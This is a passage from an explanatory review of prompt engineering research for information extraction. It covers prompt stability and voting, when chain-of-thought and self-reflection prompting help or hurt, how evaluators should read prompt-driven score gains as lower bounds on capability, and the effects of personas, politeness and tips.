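where $F$ is accuracy and $R$ is the flip rate, the share of predictions that change between the prompt and its paraphrases. A language model receives the current prompt with examples of wrong and unstable predictions, and proposes new versions. The program keeps the best version if it raises $J$, and then repeats the process.

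The search is needed because an accurate prompt isn't necessarily stable. Among several prompts compared for Llama 3 70B, some with similar accuracy had very different flip rates. The search ran first with accuracy as the only goal, then with equal weights of 0.5 on accuracy and stability. The tasks were to judge whether a record supports an instruction, judge whether another model's response is correct, and identify the type of multiple sclerosis recorded in a note. The table shows the change from the first goal to the second.

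| Task | Model | Accuracy | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction supported | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.7% → 78.7% | 7.8% → 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 63.3% → 52.7% | 30.9% → 3.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 65.3% → 64.7% | 24.9% → 24.2% |
| Response correct | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.0% → 65.3% | 8.9% → 1.8% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 60.7% → 57.3% | 22.9% → 16.9% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 58.0% → 53.3% | 45.3% → 26.2% |
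| Type of multiple sclerosis | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% → 84.0% | 7.3% → 8.2% |
| | Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% → 68.0% | 22.0% → 19.6% |
| | GPT-OSS-20B | 87.3% → 88.0% | 17.1% → 15.6% |

The flip rate fell in eight of the nine cases, but only four of these reductions were larger than the standard deviation across the three runs. Each run used the same 50 examples, apparently both to guide the search and to measure its result, so the prompts may do worse on new records. The task closest to extraction, identifying the type of multiple sclerosis, benefited least.

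The drop in Llama 4 Maverick's flip rate from 30.9% to 3.6% is the most striking result but also the least reassuring, because the model's accuracy on a yes-or-no task ended up close to chance. A prompt that makes a model always answer yes has a flip rate of 0 and, with equal numbers of yes and no items, a $J$ of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Maverick's more accurate prompt scores 0.16 and its more stable one 0.25, so a useless prompt can score at least as high as either. The study doesn't report whether Maverick gave nearly constant answers.

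Average accuracy over all the paraphrases would be a safer goal. A constant answer would then score only 0.5, so stability would count only when the answers were correct. A prompt found this way may still have to be replaced when the model changes, because Sadrieh's two models rarely shared a best template.

### Combining several prompts

A developer can also ask the same question in several ways and combine the answers. Sadrieh describes Ask Me Anything, a method from 2022 that turns each input into several questions and weighs the answers against one another without labelled data. The combined answers could be better than those from a single hand-tuned prompt.

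Taking a majority vote across wordings can raise or lower accuracy. Suppose a model gets an item right under 70% of wordings. If the wordings are independent, the majority of five is right 84% of the time, and two separate votes disagree 27% of the time, compared with 42% for two single prompts. If the model gets the item right under only 40% of wordings, the majority is right just 32% of the time. Voting reduces the random part of $b_j$ and $r_{ij}$, but it can't correct an item whose average leaning $e_i$ is wrong.

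In extraction, the vote has to be on individual facts, because whole lists rarely match. Suppose five prompts about the Larkpace notice all return email address, date of birth and location. Three also return heart rate, two return contacts, and one returns card number. Keeping the items returned by at least three prompts gives exactly the four correct ones. Keeping everything would add two errors, and keeping only unanimous items would lose heart rate. The threshold therefore trades precision against recall, and a small labelled sample can help set it. Slightly different names for the same fact have to be matched before counting.

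Of these remedies, voting needs the least access because it uses only the model's answers, but voting with five prompts means running the model five times on every document. It also shows where the prompts disagree, as they do here on heart rate and contacts, so a person can check those facts. Searching for a stable prompt takes extra work at the start but none afterwards, and it needs labelled examples. Training on varied prompts has the strongest evidence from tasks similar to extraction. It suits an organisation that already has labelled data and is tuning its own model, because rewriting the same examples in a few templates adds little work.

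## When does asking the model to reason improve its answers?

Asking a model to reason helps most when it must work out the answer, as in arithmetic or logic puzzles. When the answer is already in the passage, as it often is in extraction, asking for reasoning usually changes little and can make the answer worse. Many current models also reason before answering without being asked, so the request adds less than it did in 2022.

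### From worked examples to a single sentence

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write intermediate steps before its answer. In the original form, which Jason Wei and colleagues introduced in 2022, the prompt contains a few problems solved step by step, and the model imitates them. Someone has to write such examples for each new kind of task.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence. Suppose the question is how far someone ran in a week with three runs of 5 km and two of 8 km. Their zero-shot method has two stages:

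1. The software sends the question followed by "Let's think step by step." The model continues the text, for example by writing that three runs of 5 km make 15 km, two runs of 8 km make 16 km, and the total is 31 km.
2. The software sends the question and the reasoning back to the model and adds "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". The model completes the sentence with 31, and a program reads off the first number.

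The second prompt is needed because the answer could appear anywhere in the free-form reasoning. Its wording depends on the type of answer. For multiple-choice questions, for example, it ends with "among A through E, the answer is".

In the main tests, asking text-davinci-002, a GPT-3-class model, to reason raised its accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of school problems with several steps, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder GSM8K. Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, improved from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The written steps mattered much more than having examples. Text-davinci-002 got 33.8% of MultiArith right with eight examples that gave only the answers, and 93.0% with eight that showed the working.

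The wording of the added sentence also mattered. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, including these:

| Phrase | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No added phrase | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
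| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

All nine phrases that encouraged reasoning helped, but the best beat the worst by 33 points. Irrelevant phrases did not help, so the gain didn't come simply from adding text. "First," worked almost as well as the full sentence, probably because text that follows it is likely to list steps.

The method did little for small models. As models in the GPT-3 and PaLM families grew, accuracy stayed low or rose slowly without the phrase, but rose steeply in the largest models with it. The larger models also wrote better reasoning.

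### The tasks that did not gain

Kojima and colleagues repeated most tasks with "The answer is" as the second prompt, instead of the one suited to the type of answer. The table shows accuracy without and with "Let's think step by step".

| Task | Suited answer prompt | "The answer is" |
|---|---|---|
| MultiArith (several-step arithmetic) | 17.7% → 78.7% | 22.7% → 79.3% |
| AddSub (simple arithmetic) | 72.2% → 69.6% | 77.0% → 74.7% |
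| Tracking shuffled objects | 31.3% → 52.4% | 29.7% → 52.9% |
| Coin flips (heads up or not) | 12.8% → 91.4% | 53.8% → 87.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.8% → 64.6% | 72.6% → 64.0% |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 12.7% → 54.8% | 54.3% → 52.3% |

Asking the model to reason didn't improve its answers to simple arithmetic and common-sense questions. On StrategyQA, it seems to add 42 points when the second prompt, which asks for the final answer, is suited to the questions, but the gain disappears when that prompt is just "The answer is". Guessing would score about 50% on yes-or-no questions, so the 12.7% score without reasoning probably comes from answers in a form that the program couldn't match. The same problem inflates the gain on coin flips, although a real gain of about 34 points remains. The MultiArith result hardly depends on the second prompt.

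On a common-sense question about where a well-used toy car is likely to be, the model correctly chose "a child's room" when it answered immediately. When prompted to reason first, it noted that a child's room is in a house and chose "house". In arithmetic, it sometimes reached the right result, kept reasoning, and changed it to a wrong one. Both kinds of error could easily occur in extraction, where a model may find the right phrase but then reason further and choose a wrong one.

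### Why written steps can help

A language model runs the same number of layers for every token, however hard the question is. If the first token it writes is the answer, it has to finish working out that answer in a single pass through those layers. Writing 100 tokens of reasoning first gives it 100 more passes.

The written steps also become input for what follows. If $x$ is the prompt, $z$ a possible chain of steps and $a$ an answer, then

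$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z)$$

In practice, the model writes one chain of reasoning and answers from it. Once the chain contains "15 km" and "16 km", "31" is a very likely continuation. A mistake in the chain can make a wrong answer just as likely.

Whether the steps are worth the risk depends on the question. Here are four about the Larkpace notice:

| Question | What the model has to do |
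|---|---|
| Does Larkpace store a runner's date of birth? | Copy a fact from one sentence |
| What does Larkpace store about someone who has an account but has never gone for a run? | Combine facts, and return only the email address and date of birth |
| How many kinds of data does Larkpace store about a runner with a chest strap? | Count four items in three sentences |
| If Larkpace deleted location data after 90 days, when would it delete the data from a run on 3 March? | Convert a period into a date, 1 June |

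Written steps help little with the first question. In the others, the model can use them to record a partial result, such as a list of the items before it counts them.

Writing out reasoning steps can improve accuracy on multi-step problems but reduce it on simple extraction, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a model solves 18% of four-step problems when it answers immediately, but gets each step right 94% of the time when it writes the steps out. If every step must be right, writing them out raises accuracy to $0.94^4$, or about 78%. Now suppose the model copies a stated fact correctly 97% of the time when it answers immediately. If it first works through three unnecessary steps, each 98% reliable, and any mistake spoils the answer, accuracy falls to $0.97 \times 0.98^3$, or about 91%.

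Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, tested which part of solving a problem benefits from reasoning. On mathematics problems, they had models write a plan as a short program that turned the facts in the question into variables and relations. The model then answered directly from the plan or worked through it step by step, or an ordinary computer ran the program. On many datasets, most of the gain came from working through the plan and little from having one. Running the program usually did better still.

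Asking the model to reason therefore seems to help mainly with doing calculations and keeping track of the results. For extraction, this suggests having the model return the separate facts and using ordinary code for counts, totals and date conversions.

### Where the gains occur

Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared chain-of-thought prompts with direct ones, in 1,218 experiments. The average gain from chain-of-thought prompts was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks (such as sorting words or tracking the state of objects), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, average accuracy was 56.8% with chain-of-thought prompts and 56.1% without.

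That last group includes information extraction, which is in the same category as reading comprehension. Sprague and colleagues don't count the 0.7-point difference as a success, because writing out the reasoning steps takes more computation. A fair comparison would give the direct prompt the same amount of computation, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

Their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. The largest gain was 66.9 points, on GSM8K, while scores on common-sense and reading questions improved little or not at all. On the knowledge test MMLU, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

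Chain-of-thought prompts do not always help when a model has to combine facts. They brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts in sequence. But many models improved on StrategyQA, and some improved on MuSR, which includes murder mysteries where the solver has to weigh motive, means and opportunity. Combining two stated facts may be easy enough for a model to do without writing out the steps. Writing them out seems to help more as the number of partial results grows.

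Even the gains in mathematics are not always easy to reproduce. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) compared chain-of-thought prompts with unmodified ones on several models and benchmarks. With all models combined, the largest improvement was 2.78 points, on the arithmetic benchmark NumGLUE, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). This may be partly because newer models often write out steps without being asked, so the prompt changes less. But the result was similar where only the chain-of-thought prompt produced longer answers.

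In a 2025 report on the decreasing value of chain-of-thought prompting, Wharton School researchers tested models on very hard science questions. Models without built-in reasoning did slightly better on average when asked to think step by step, but they also got some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without that instruction. Models with built-in reasoning gained little or nothing and took longer to answer.

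### Models that reason without being asked

Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained many models to write a long chain of reasoning before every answer. Users can turn the reasoning off in some of them, such as Alibaba's Qwen3. Switching it on and off is a cleaner experiment than changing the prompt, because the same model can do the same task in both modes.

Instructions about how to reason seem to do little for these models. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen3 models two elaborate prompts with instructions to identify the important conditions before solving a mathematics problem. Neither prompt noticeably changed accuracy or output length compared with an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning.

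Changing the input had a larger effect. Struppek and colleagues had GPT-5 mini extract the facts from each problem into a short numbered list, then gave Qwen3 models only the list and the question. On competition-style problems, the largest Qwen3 model used about 2,300 tokens per problem instead of 4,400, with the same score. On easy word problems, its output shrank to about a third of its original length. A problem counted as solved if any of five attempts was right, so the score could hide a small loss of reliability. The result still suggests that extracting the facts first can shorten a model's reasoning.

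Whether built-in reasoning improves extraction depends on the task. *Do not be greedy, Think Twice* tested it on filling in event templates from whole documents. It compared Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off, and Llama 3.3 70B with a version that DeepSeek's developers had trained to reason. With few exceptions, the reasoning models did better. The gap was widest on BETTER, a dataset with long documents, complicated guidelines and detailed templates. This fits Kim and colleagues' result that DeepSeek's reasoning model did much better than its chat model with full annotation guidelines.

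Scores on BETTER were still low. Qwen3 with reasoning scored 16.1 out of 100 when it always picked the most probable token, and GPT-5.5 scored 28.0. When the researchers sampled 64 answers from Qwen3 for each document and used the answer key to pick the best, the score was 36.7. Qwen3 could therefore often produce a much better template than its first one, but a user without the answer key can't tell which one is best.

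A simple majority vote over whole templates hardly helped, since the most common template may be empty. Choosing instead the template with the highest total F1 against all the others raised Qwen3's score to 19.5.

Reasoning made almost no difference on a simpler format. *Mapping Political-Elite Networks in Europe with a Multilingual Joint Entity-Relation Extraction Pipeline* (2026) describes a test in which a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters extracted relations between people and organisations from 110 German news articles. Its exact-match F1 was 0.3101 with reasoning and 0.3096 without. The test ran only once in each mode, and exact matching can miss improvements in meaning, but a large benefit would probably have shown up.

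Reasoning also can't supply a fact that the model doesn't have. *Think Before You Link* (2026) studied entity linking, the task of matching a name in a text to the right entry in a database. For rare names, reasoning had no significant effect when the model worked from memory. It helped when the model could also search, since it then had information to reason about. The reasoning models made one or two searches per name, while the others made three to five. Overall, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model with a search tool performed as well as an 8-billion-parameter model without reasoning, and it scored 5 to 7 points higher on rare names.

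Reasoning can improve answers but may take too much computation to use on every document. Learning to reason about which words are names made the model in *A Reasoning Paradigm for Named Entity Recognition* (2025) more accurate. But it often wrote long analyses, with exclusion rules and self-corrections, for short sentences that contained few kinds of name.

### Reasoning prompts in clinical text

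Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually made answers worse in the largest test on text resembling that of everyday extraction. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks drawn from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. The tasks included entity and event extraction, classification, question answering and summarization. The study compared a prompt for the answer alone with a prompt for step-by-step reasoning before the answer.

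Asking the models to reason lowered the average score of 82 of the 95 models. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6, and weaker models generally lost more. Of the 13 models that improved, 10 gained less than a point. Scores also fell when Wu and colleagues rewrote the prompts in four ways and reran four of the models, so one unlucky wording can't explain the drop.

The loss grew with the length of the reasoning. For GPT-4o, it rose from roughly 5 points for the shortest chains to roughly 15 for the longest, even though both prompts were tested on the same items. Shorter reasoning wouldn't necessarily fix this, because a model may write more when it is already going wrong. The losses were smaller when the reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the source text. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations that weren't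 in the input, which is consistent with models drifting away from the source text.

Formatting may account for part of the decline. One analysis included only models that gave a valid response to more than 90% of the step-by-step prompts, which implies that other models failed more often. The published averages also combine all 87 tasks, so they don't show how much performance declined on extraction alone.

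Sivarajkumar, Kelley and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Prompting Strategies for Large Language Models*, obtained more favourable results with the older GPT-3.5. They compared several types of prompt on five clinical tasks. A simple prompt only made the request, and a heuristic prompt gave rules for finding the answer. These are the zero-shot accuracies, with chain-of-thought prompts for comparison:

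| Task | Simple | Heuristic | Chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of an abbreviation | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Treatments in an abstract | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| What an expression refers to | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Whether a patient takes a drug | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Dose, frequency and similar details | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Chain-of-thought prompting helped most with working out what an expression such as "the patient" refers to, which requires connecting different parts of a note. It didn't help with medication status. But the heuristic prompt did at least as well on every task, so the gains may have come from telling the model more about the task rather than from the reasoning itself. The researchers also refined each prompt by trying it on sample data, and most tasks had only about 100 annotated examples.

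Chain-of-thought prompting didn't reliably help other models. On the same reference task, it scored 0.71 with Google's Gemini, compared with 0.81 for a fill-in-the-blank prompt. In Dennstädt and colleagues' mammography study, it helped some models and hurt others.

### Reasoning prompts for relations

Polat, Tiddi and Groth, in *Testing Prompt Engineering Methods for Knowledge Extraction from Text*, tested 17 prompts for extracting relations from 446 short texts as triples, such as "Porsche Panamera, manufacturer, Porsche". The best results came from a one-line instruction with three examples chosen by software for their similarity to the text. The table shows GPT-4's results with three such examples. "Types fit" is the share of checkable triples whose two items are the right kind for the relation, according to the database Wikidata.

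| Method | F1 | Types fit |
|---|---|---|
| Simple instruction | 0.11 | 61% |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.06 | 50% |
| Draft the triples, then remove wrong ones | 0.06 | 51% |
| State background knowledge first | 0.09 | 61% |
| Alternate between thoughts and actions | 0.07 | 50% |

All the F1 scores are very low because the prompts didn't list the permitted relations and a triple had to match the answer key exactly. For instance, "founding member of" would not match "member of". Checking types avoids that problem but is a weak test of truth, since a triple that names the wrong car company as the manufacturer would pass.

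Polat and colleagues conclude that it may be unnecessary to treat extraction as a reasoning task. Their results support this for the prompts they used, but some of the reasoning demonstrated in those prompts was poor. In one example for the draft-and-remove method, the reasoning rejects the triple stating that Airbus makes the Airbus A380, on the grounds that the relation doesn't hold. The final answer is then the same triple with a capital letter. A model that imitated this would learn very little about checking facts, so better worked examples might still help.

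### Asking the model to check its own answer

A self-reflection prompt asks the model to reason after it answers instead of before. In *Performance of large language models and prompt engineering strategies for data extraction*, Oami, Okada and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of prompt on 36 medical studies about sepsis. Three models extracted background items, such as the study design and patients' characteristics, and outcome items, such as the number of deaths in each group.

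The chain-of-thought version put "Let's think step by step" before the original prompt. The self-reflection version told the model to review its previous answer, find problems and improve it. The researchers ran everything in three sessions. For outcomes, the table gives errors from only the first session, which had 208 items.

| Model | Background items without error: original → chain-of-thought → self-reflection | Outcome errors, in the same order |
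|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% → 82.2% → 85.0% | 77 → 80 → 91 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% → 91.0% → 93.5% | 31 → 38 → 47 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% → 89.2% → 91.7% | 143 → 136 → 80 |

On background items, chain-of-thought prompting changed accuracy by at most 1.4 points, and self-reflection raised it by 1.1 to 3.4 points. These differences are small compared with the variation between sessions. Given the same prompt, ChatGPT-4o produced consistent output across the three sessions for only 76.3% of background items.

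Outcome items were harder, at least for ChatGPT-4o and Gemini. With the original prompt, ChatGPT-4o extracted 64.4% of them without error, Claude 80.7% and Gemini 27.8%, averaged over the sessions. Outcomes were also scored more strictly, because they had to have the right numbers, while a background item counted as correct if about 80% of the information was right.

Oami and colleagues write that chain-of-thought and self-reflection prompts modestly improved outcome extraction for Claude and Gemini. In the first session, however, Claude's errors rose from 31 to 38 with chain-of-thought prompting and to 47 with self-reflection. A single session is weak evidence. ChatGPT-4o also made more background errors with self-reflection in the first session, 93 compared with 79, but its average over all three sessions improved.

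Gemini's improvement on outcomes is too large to dismiss in this way. With self-reflection, its average share of error-free items rose from 27.8% to 63.0%. Most of its original errors were omissions, and in the first session the number of missing values fell from 136 to 73. The second request seems to have made Gemini fill in values it had skipped, so the gain may reflect a more complete answer more than better reasoning. Asking for a complete list initially might have achieved some of the same gain, but the study didn't test this.

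Self-reflection also took much longer. The time per article for background items rose from 39.7 to 97.7 seconds with ChatGPT-4o, from 29.2 to 68.3 with Claude and from 32.7 to 59.0 with Gemini. A second pass may be worth the extra time for a model that leaves many fields empty, but for Claude's background items it more than doubled the time for a gain of about one point. All three models date from early 2024, and the researchers used them through their ordinary web pages without controlling settings such as temperature.

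## When does a better prompt show more capability, and how should evaluators report it?

A better prompt shows more capability when it gets a model to do something it could already do but wasn't doing, for example because the old prompt left the task unclear. A score can also rise because the prompt supplies help, because the scorer now accepts the answer's format, or because someone tried many prompts and kept the one that scored highest by chance. Evaluators doing elicitation, the search for prompts and settings that bring out a model's best performance, have to rule out these other causes before they credit a model with a hidden ability.

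### Why a score rises

Suppose a new prompt raises a model's F1 on privacy notices from 0.50 to 0.80.

| Cause | Example | What the gain shows |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer task | The old prompt asked for "data practices", the new one asks which personal data the app stores | The model could already extract these items |
| Added information or computation | The new prompt includes the notice, or has the model write out steps before it counts | The model can use the help, but may be unable to do the task without it |
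| Accepted format | The new prompt names the field that the scoring program looks for | The model is no better at extraction, and the old score was too low |

Evaluators can grade the old prompt's answers by hand to see whether a gain comes from answer format. Format probably explains the apparent gain that Kojima and colleagues reported on StrategyQA. To check whether the new prompt gave the model extra help, evaluators can add the same facts and the same room for reasoning to the old prompt. If a gain remains after both checks and is too large to be chance, it probably comes from a clearer description of the task.

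A definition that restates the ordinary meaning of "disease" clarifies the task, but one that sets out the four labels of NCBI Disease supplies conventions that a model may never have learned.

### Do examples teach a task or locate it?

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, argued that GPT-3 often learns nothing from the examples in a few-shot prompt. Their main example is translation, where a handful of French sentences with English versions can't teach French vocabulary and grammar, so GPT-3 must have learned these in training. On this view, the examples mainly show the model which of its known tasks to perform. Reynolds and McDonell call this task location. If they are right, a clear prompt without examples should do about as well.

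The test used two GPT-3 models. Scores are in BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Prompt | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Original format, no examples | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Original format, 10 examples | 25.1 | 27.9 |
| Language names and colons, no examples | 23.5 | 33.3 |
| Language names and colons, 1 example | 18.0 | 27.6 |
| Language names and colons, 10 examples | 24.1 | 33.4 |
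| "Masterful French translator", no examples | 26.5 | 32.9 |

With the colon format, ten examples added only 0.6 and 0.1 points, which is consistent with the argument. A single example made the translations worse. Reynolds and McDonell concluded from the output that GPT-3 treated the example as an earlier part of the same story.

This result comes from one task, which the model could hardly have learned from examples. Brown and colleagues' published scores with 64 examples, 36.4 and 38.3, were also higher than the scores for every zero-shot prompt in the table. Reynolds and McDonell could not run 64 examples, and most of their reruns of the original prompts scored lower than the published results, so it isn't clear how much the additional examples contributed.

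Later results only partly support task location. Agrawal and colleagues found that an example with a wrong answer helped as much as one with the right answer, which fits task location. The large effect of "Let's think step by step" also fits, since that sentence contains no example. But on multi-step arithmetic, eight worked examples helped text-davinci-002 more than that sentence did. In extraction, examples can also show a boundary rule that exists only in one project's guidelines. Task location therefore seems to explain the effect of prompts well for familiar tasks but poorly for rules specific to one project.

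A simple formula separates the two effects. Let $q$ be the share of attempts in which the model performs the intended task, and $a$ its accuracy when it does. If the other attempts score nothing, the expected score is

$$\text{score} = q\,a$$

If $a$ is 0.8, increasing $q$ from 0.4 to 0.9 raises the score from 0.32 to 0.72, although the model is no better at the task. An example that teaches the model something raises $a$ instead. Evaluators can't distinguish the two from the score alone, but they often can by reading the output, because a reply that continues a story is easy to tell from a bad translation.

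Reynolds and McDonell expected $q$ to be low in GPT-3 because the model predicts continuations that many different writers might produce. A good prompt therefore has to rule out the ones the user doesn't want. Instruction tuning made this easier. In *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026) describe a shift from showing GPT-3 a pattern to telling GPT-3.5 what the user wants.

### Why one prompt gives only a lower bound

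Since $q$ can't exceed 1, the expected score under one prompt can't exceed $a$. Success under one prompt shows that a model can do a task, unless it was lucky or the prompt gave the answer away, but a model that fails might have succeeded under another prompt.

This matters most when evaluators want to know whether a model has a dangerous ability. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, advise evaluators to use the best available techniques and still treat the result as a lower bound, since someone may find a better technique after release. They also recommend a safety buffer, so that developers act before the measured ability reaches the level that worries them. Their example is Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and an evaluation threshold as met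 if the model passed half the tasks.

### Prompting gains as training compute

Ten points on one benchmark may represent a much bigger improvement than ten points on another. To compare techniques, Davidson and colleagues ask how much more computation in training would have produced the same gain. They call the ratio the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

1. Measure a model trained with compute $C$, without the technique.
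2. Measure it again with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the technique would need to match the second score.
4. Divide $C'$ by $C$.

On SuperGLUE, a collection of language tasks, GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a few examples outperformed the 175-billion-parameter version with none. Both had trained on the same amount of text, so the compute ratio is about 175/6.7, or 26, and the CEG is at least that. These are the estimates for prompting:

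| Technique and models | Task | CEG |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, GPT-3 | SuperGLUE | over 26 |
| Few-shot, GPT-3 | CoQA (questions about a passage) | about 2 |
| Chain-of-thought, PaLM | GSM8K (school mathematics) | about 9 |
| Chain-of-thought, PaLM | Letter Concat (joining letters from words) | over 67 |
| Chain-of-thought, later models | Seven mostly non-mathematical tests | 1.2 to 2 |

CoQA is the task closest to extraction, and its gain is among the smallest. None of these techniques needs retraining, but they all increase the computation needed for each answer. Davidson and colleagues estimate that adding a few examples to the prompt multiplies it by 5 to 50, and that chain-of-thought prompting multiplies it by up to 10.

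Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and their method tends to produce high estimates. When a benchmark offered several comparisons, they usually kept the one with the highest CEG. The calculation also assumes that developers trained the larger model efficiently. Google trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, so the extra compute improved the model less than it could have, and chain-of-thought prompting looked better by comparison. This is one reason the estimates from later models are so much lower. On an eighth test, the larger of the later models scored below the smaller one, which made the estimate meaningless.

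A high CEG can also mean that training compute does little for the task. If a score rises by $s$ points for every tenfold increase in compute, a technique that adds $g$ points has

$$\text{CEG} = 10^{g/s}$$

A 6-point gain is then worth twice the compute if $s$ is 20, and 1,000 times the compute if $s$ is 2.

A poor baseline prompt also inflates CEG estimates. In Reynolds and McDonell's test, changing the format raised the larger model's zero-shot score from 18.7 to 33.3, a bigger gain than adding ten examples in the original format. Part of the few-shot gain on GPT-3 may therefore be due to poor original zero-shot prompts. I would use CEG for rough comparisons of size and wouldn't rely on any single estimate.

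### The luckiest prompt

An evaluator who tries many prompts and reports the best score risks overstating what the model can do. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the evaluator tries each on 50 items. The standard error of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{50}} \approx 0.065$$

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best prompt should therefore score about $0.70 + 1.87 \times 0.065$, or 82%, and the worst about 58%, a gap of 24 points between equally good prompts.

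The errors are rarely independent, because evaluators normally run every prompt on the same items. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best prompt beats the average by about 9 points instead of 12. The average can also be too high or too low if the 50 items happen to be easy or hard.

Held-out testing removes the bias because the evaluator chooses a prompt on one set of items and measures its accuracy on a separate set. In the example, the winner would fall back to 70% on average. If the prompts' true accuracies instead varied with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would score about 83% on the items used to choose it and have a true accuracy of about 72%. The search would have improved accuracy by about 2 points, although the score on the selection items would suggest 13. A held-out set loses its value if the evaluator sees the result and then tries more prompts.

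Choosing the best prompt separately for each question exaggerates ability even more. *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and Logeswaran, 2023) tested the effect of adding personas, such as a helpful assistant, to the system prompts of four families of models. Over 2,410 factual questions, the personas did not improve accuracy. Picking the best persona for each question improved it significantly, but doing so requires knowing the answers, and automatic methods of predicting the best persona often did no better than a random choice. Chance could produce much of this pattern. A model that guesses at random among four options, once under each of 20 personas, will be right at least once on about 99.7% of the questions.

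### Personas, politeness and tips

Expert personas have mixed effects. *Principled Personas* (2025) covers nine models and 27 tasks and reports that an expert persona usually helped or made no significant difference, but irrelevant details in the persona lowered performance by almost 30 points in some cases. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), every version of an expert persona lowered accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU. On MT-Bench, where a judge model grades written answers from 1 to 10, long personas raised scores in five of eight categories, with the largest gain, 0.65 points, in extraction.

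That is the most direct evidence for extraction, but MT-Bench has only ten questions per category, and a judge may reward more careful presentation as well as more accurate facts. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared 38 expert roles on 1,140 open-ended questions and suggests a similar trade-off. Expert roles can add structure and caution, but also hedging and jargon. The plain prompt did better on explanatory questions in several fields.

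*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the Wharton School, tested whether polite wording affects accuracy. The researchers gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 198 very hard science questions, 100 times each, with either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They counted the questions that each model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. Only one of the six comparisons between the two phrases was significant, a 6.6-point advantage for "Please" with GPT-4o-mini at the 51-run threshold.

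On single questions, GPT-4o's accuracy differed between phrases by up to 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. These are the most extreme of 198 questions, but with 100 runs per phrase, differences that large are hard to attribute to luck. The differences cancel out in the average, and nobody could have predicted which questions would benefit. Meincke and colleagues conclude that the effects of prompting depend on the question and the standard of success.

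Their result on format instructions also depends on how consistently a model must answer correctly. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer cut the share of questions that GPT-4o got right in all 100 runs by 8.6 percentage points, but changed the share it got right in most runs by only 1.5 points, which was not significant. One possible reason is that a single unreadable response is enough to fail a question under the stricter standard. If 1% of responses are unreadable, a model that otherwise always answers correctly has only a 37% chance of giving 100 readable responses in a row.

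The report also states that neither model significantly beat random guessing at the strictest threshold. That comparison assumes a guesser would pass 25% of the time, which is true only if the guesser picks one option and repeats it all 100 times. A guesser who picked at random each time would almost never pass.

Offers of money had little effect on accuracy except in one small model. *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts* (Salinas and Morstatter, 2024) added a closing sentence to prompts for 11 tasks, most of them classification. The table gives the overall accuracy.

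| Added sentence | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 2 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 57.7% | 65.0% | 78.6% |
| Thanks | 43.1% | 56.5% | 64.4% | 78.0% |
| No tip | 35.3% | 55.2% | 63.1% | 78.0% |
| $1 tip | 52.0% | 57.9% | 62.1% | 78.2% |
| $1,000 tip | 47.8% | 52.0% | 56.9% | 78.1% |

The smallest model gained 10 points from a $1 tip. But guessing would score about 42% on this mix of tasks, so without the tip the model did no better than chance. Almost any sentence that prompted usable answers might have helped it. For the largest Llama model, every tip lowered accuracy.

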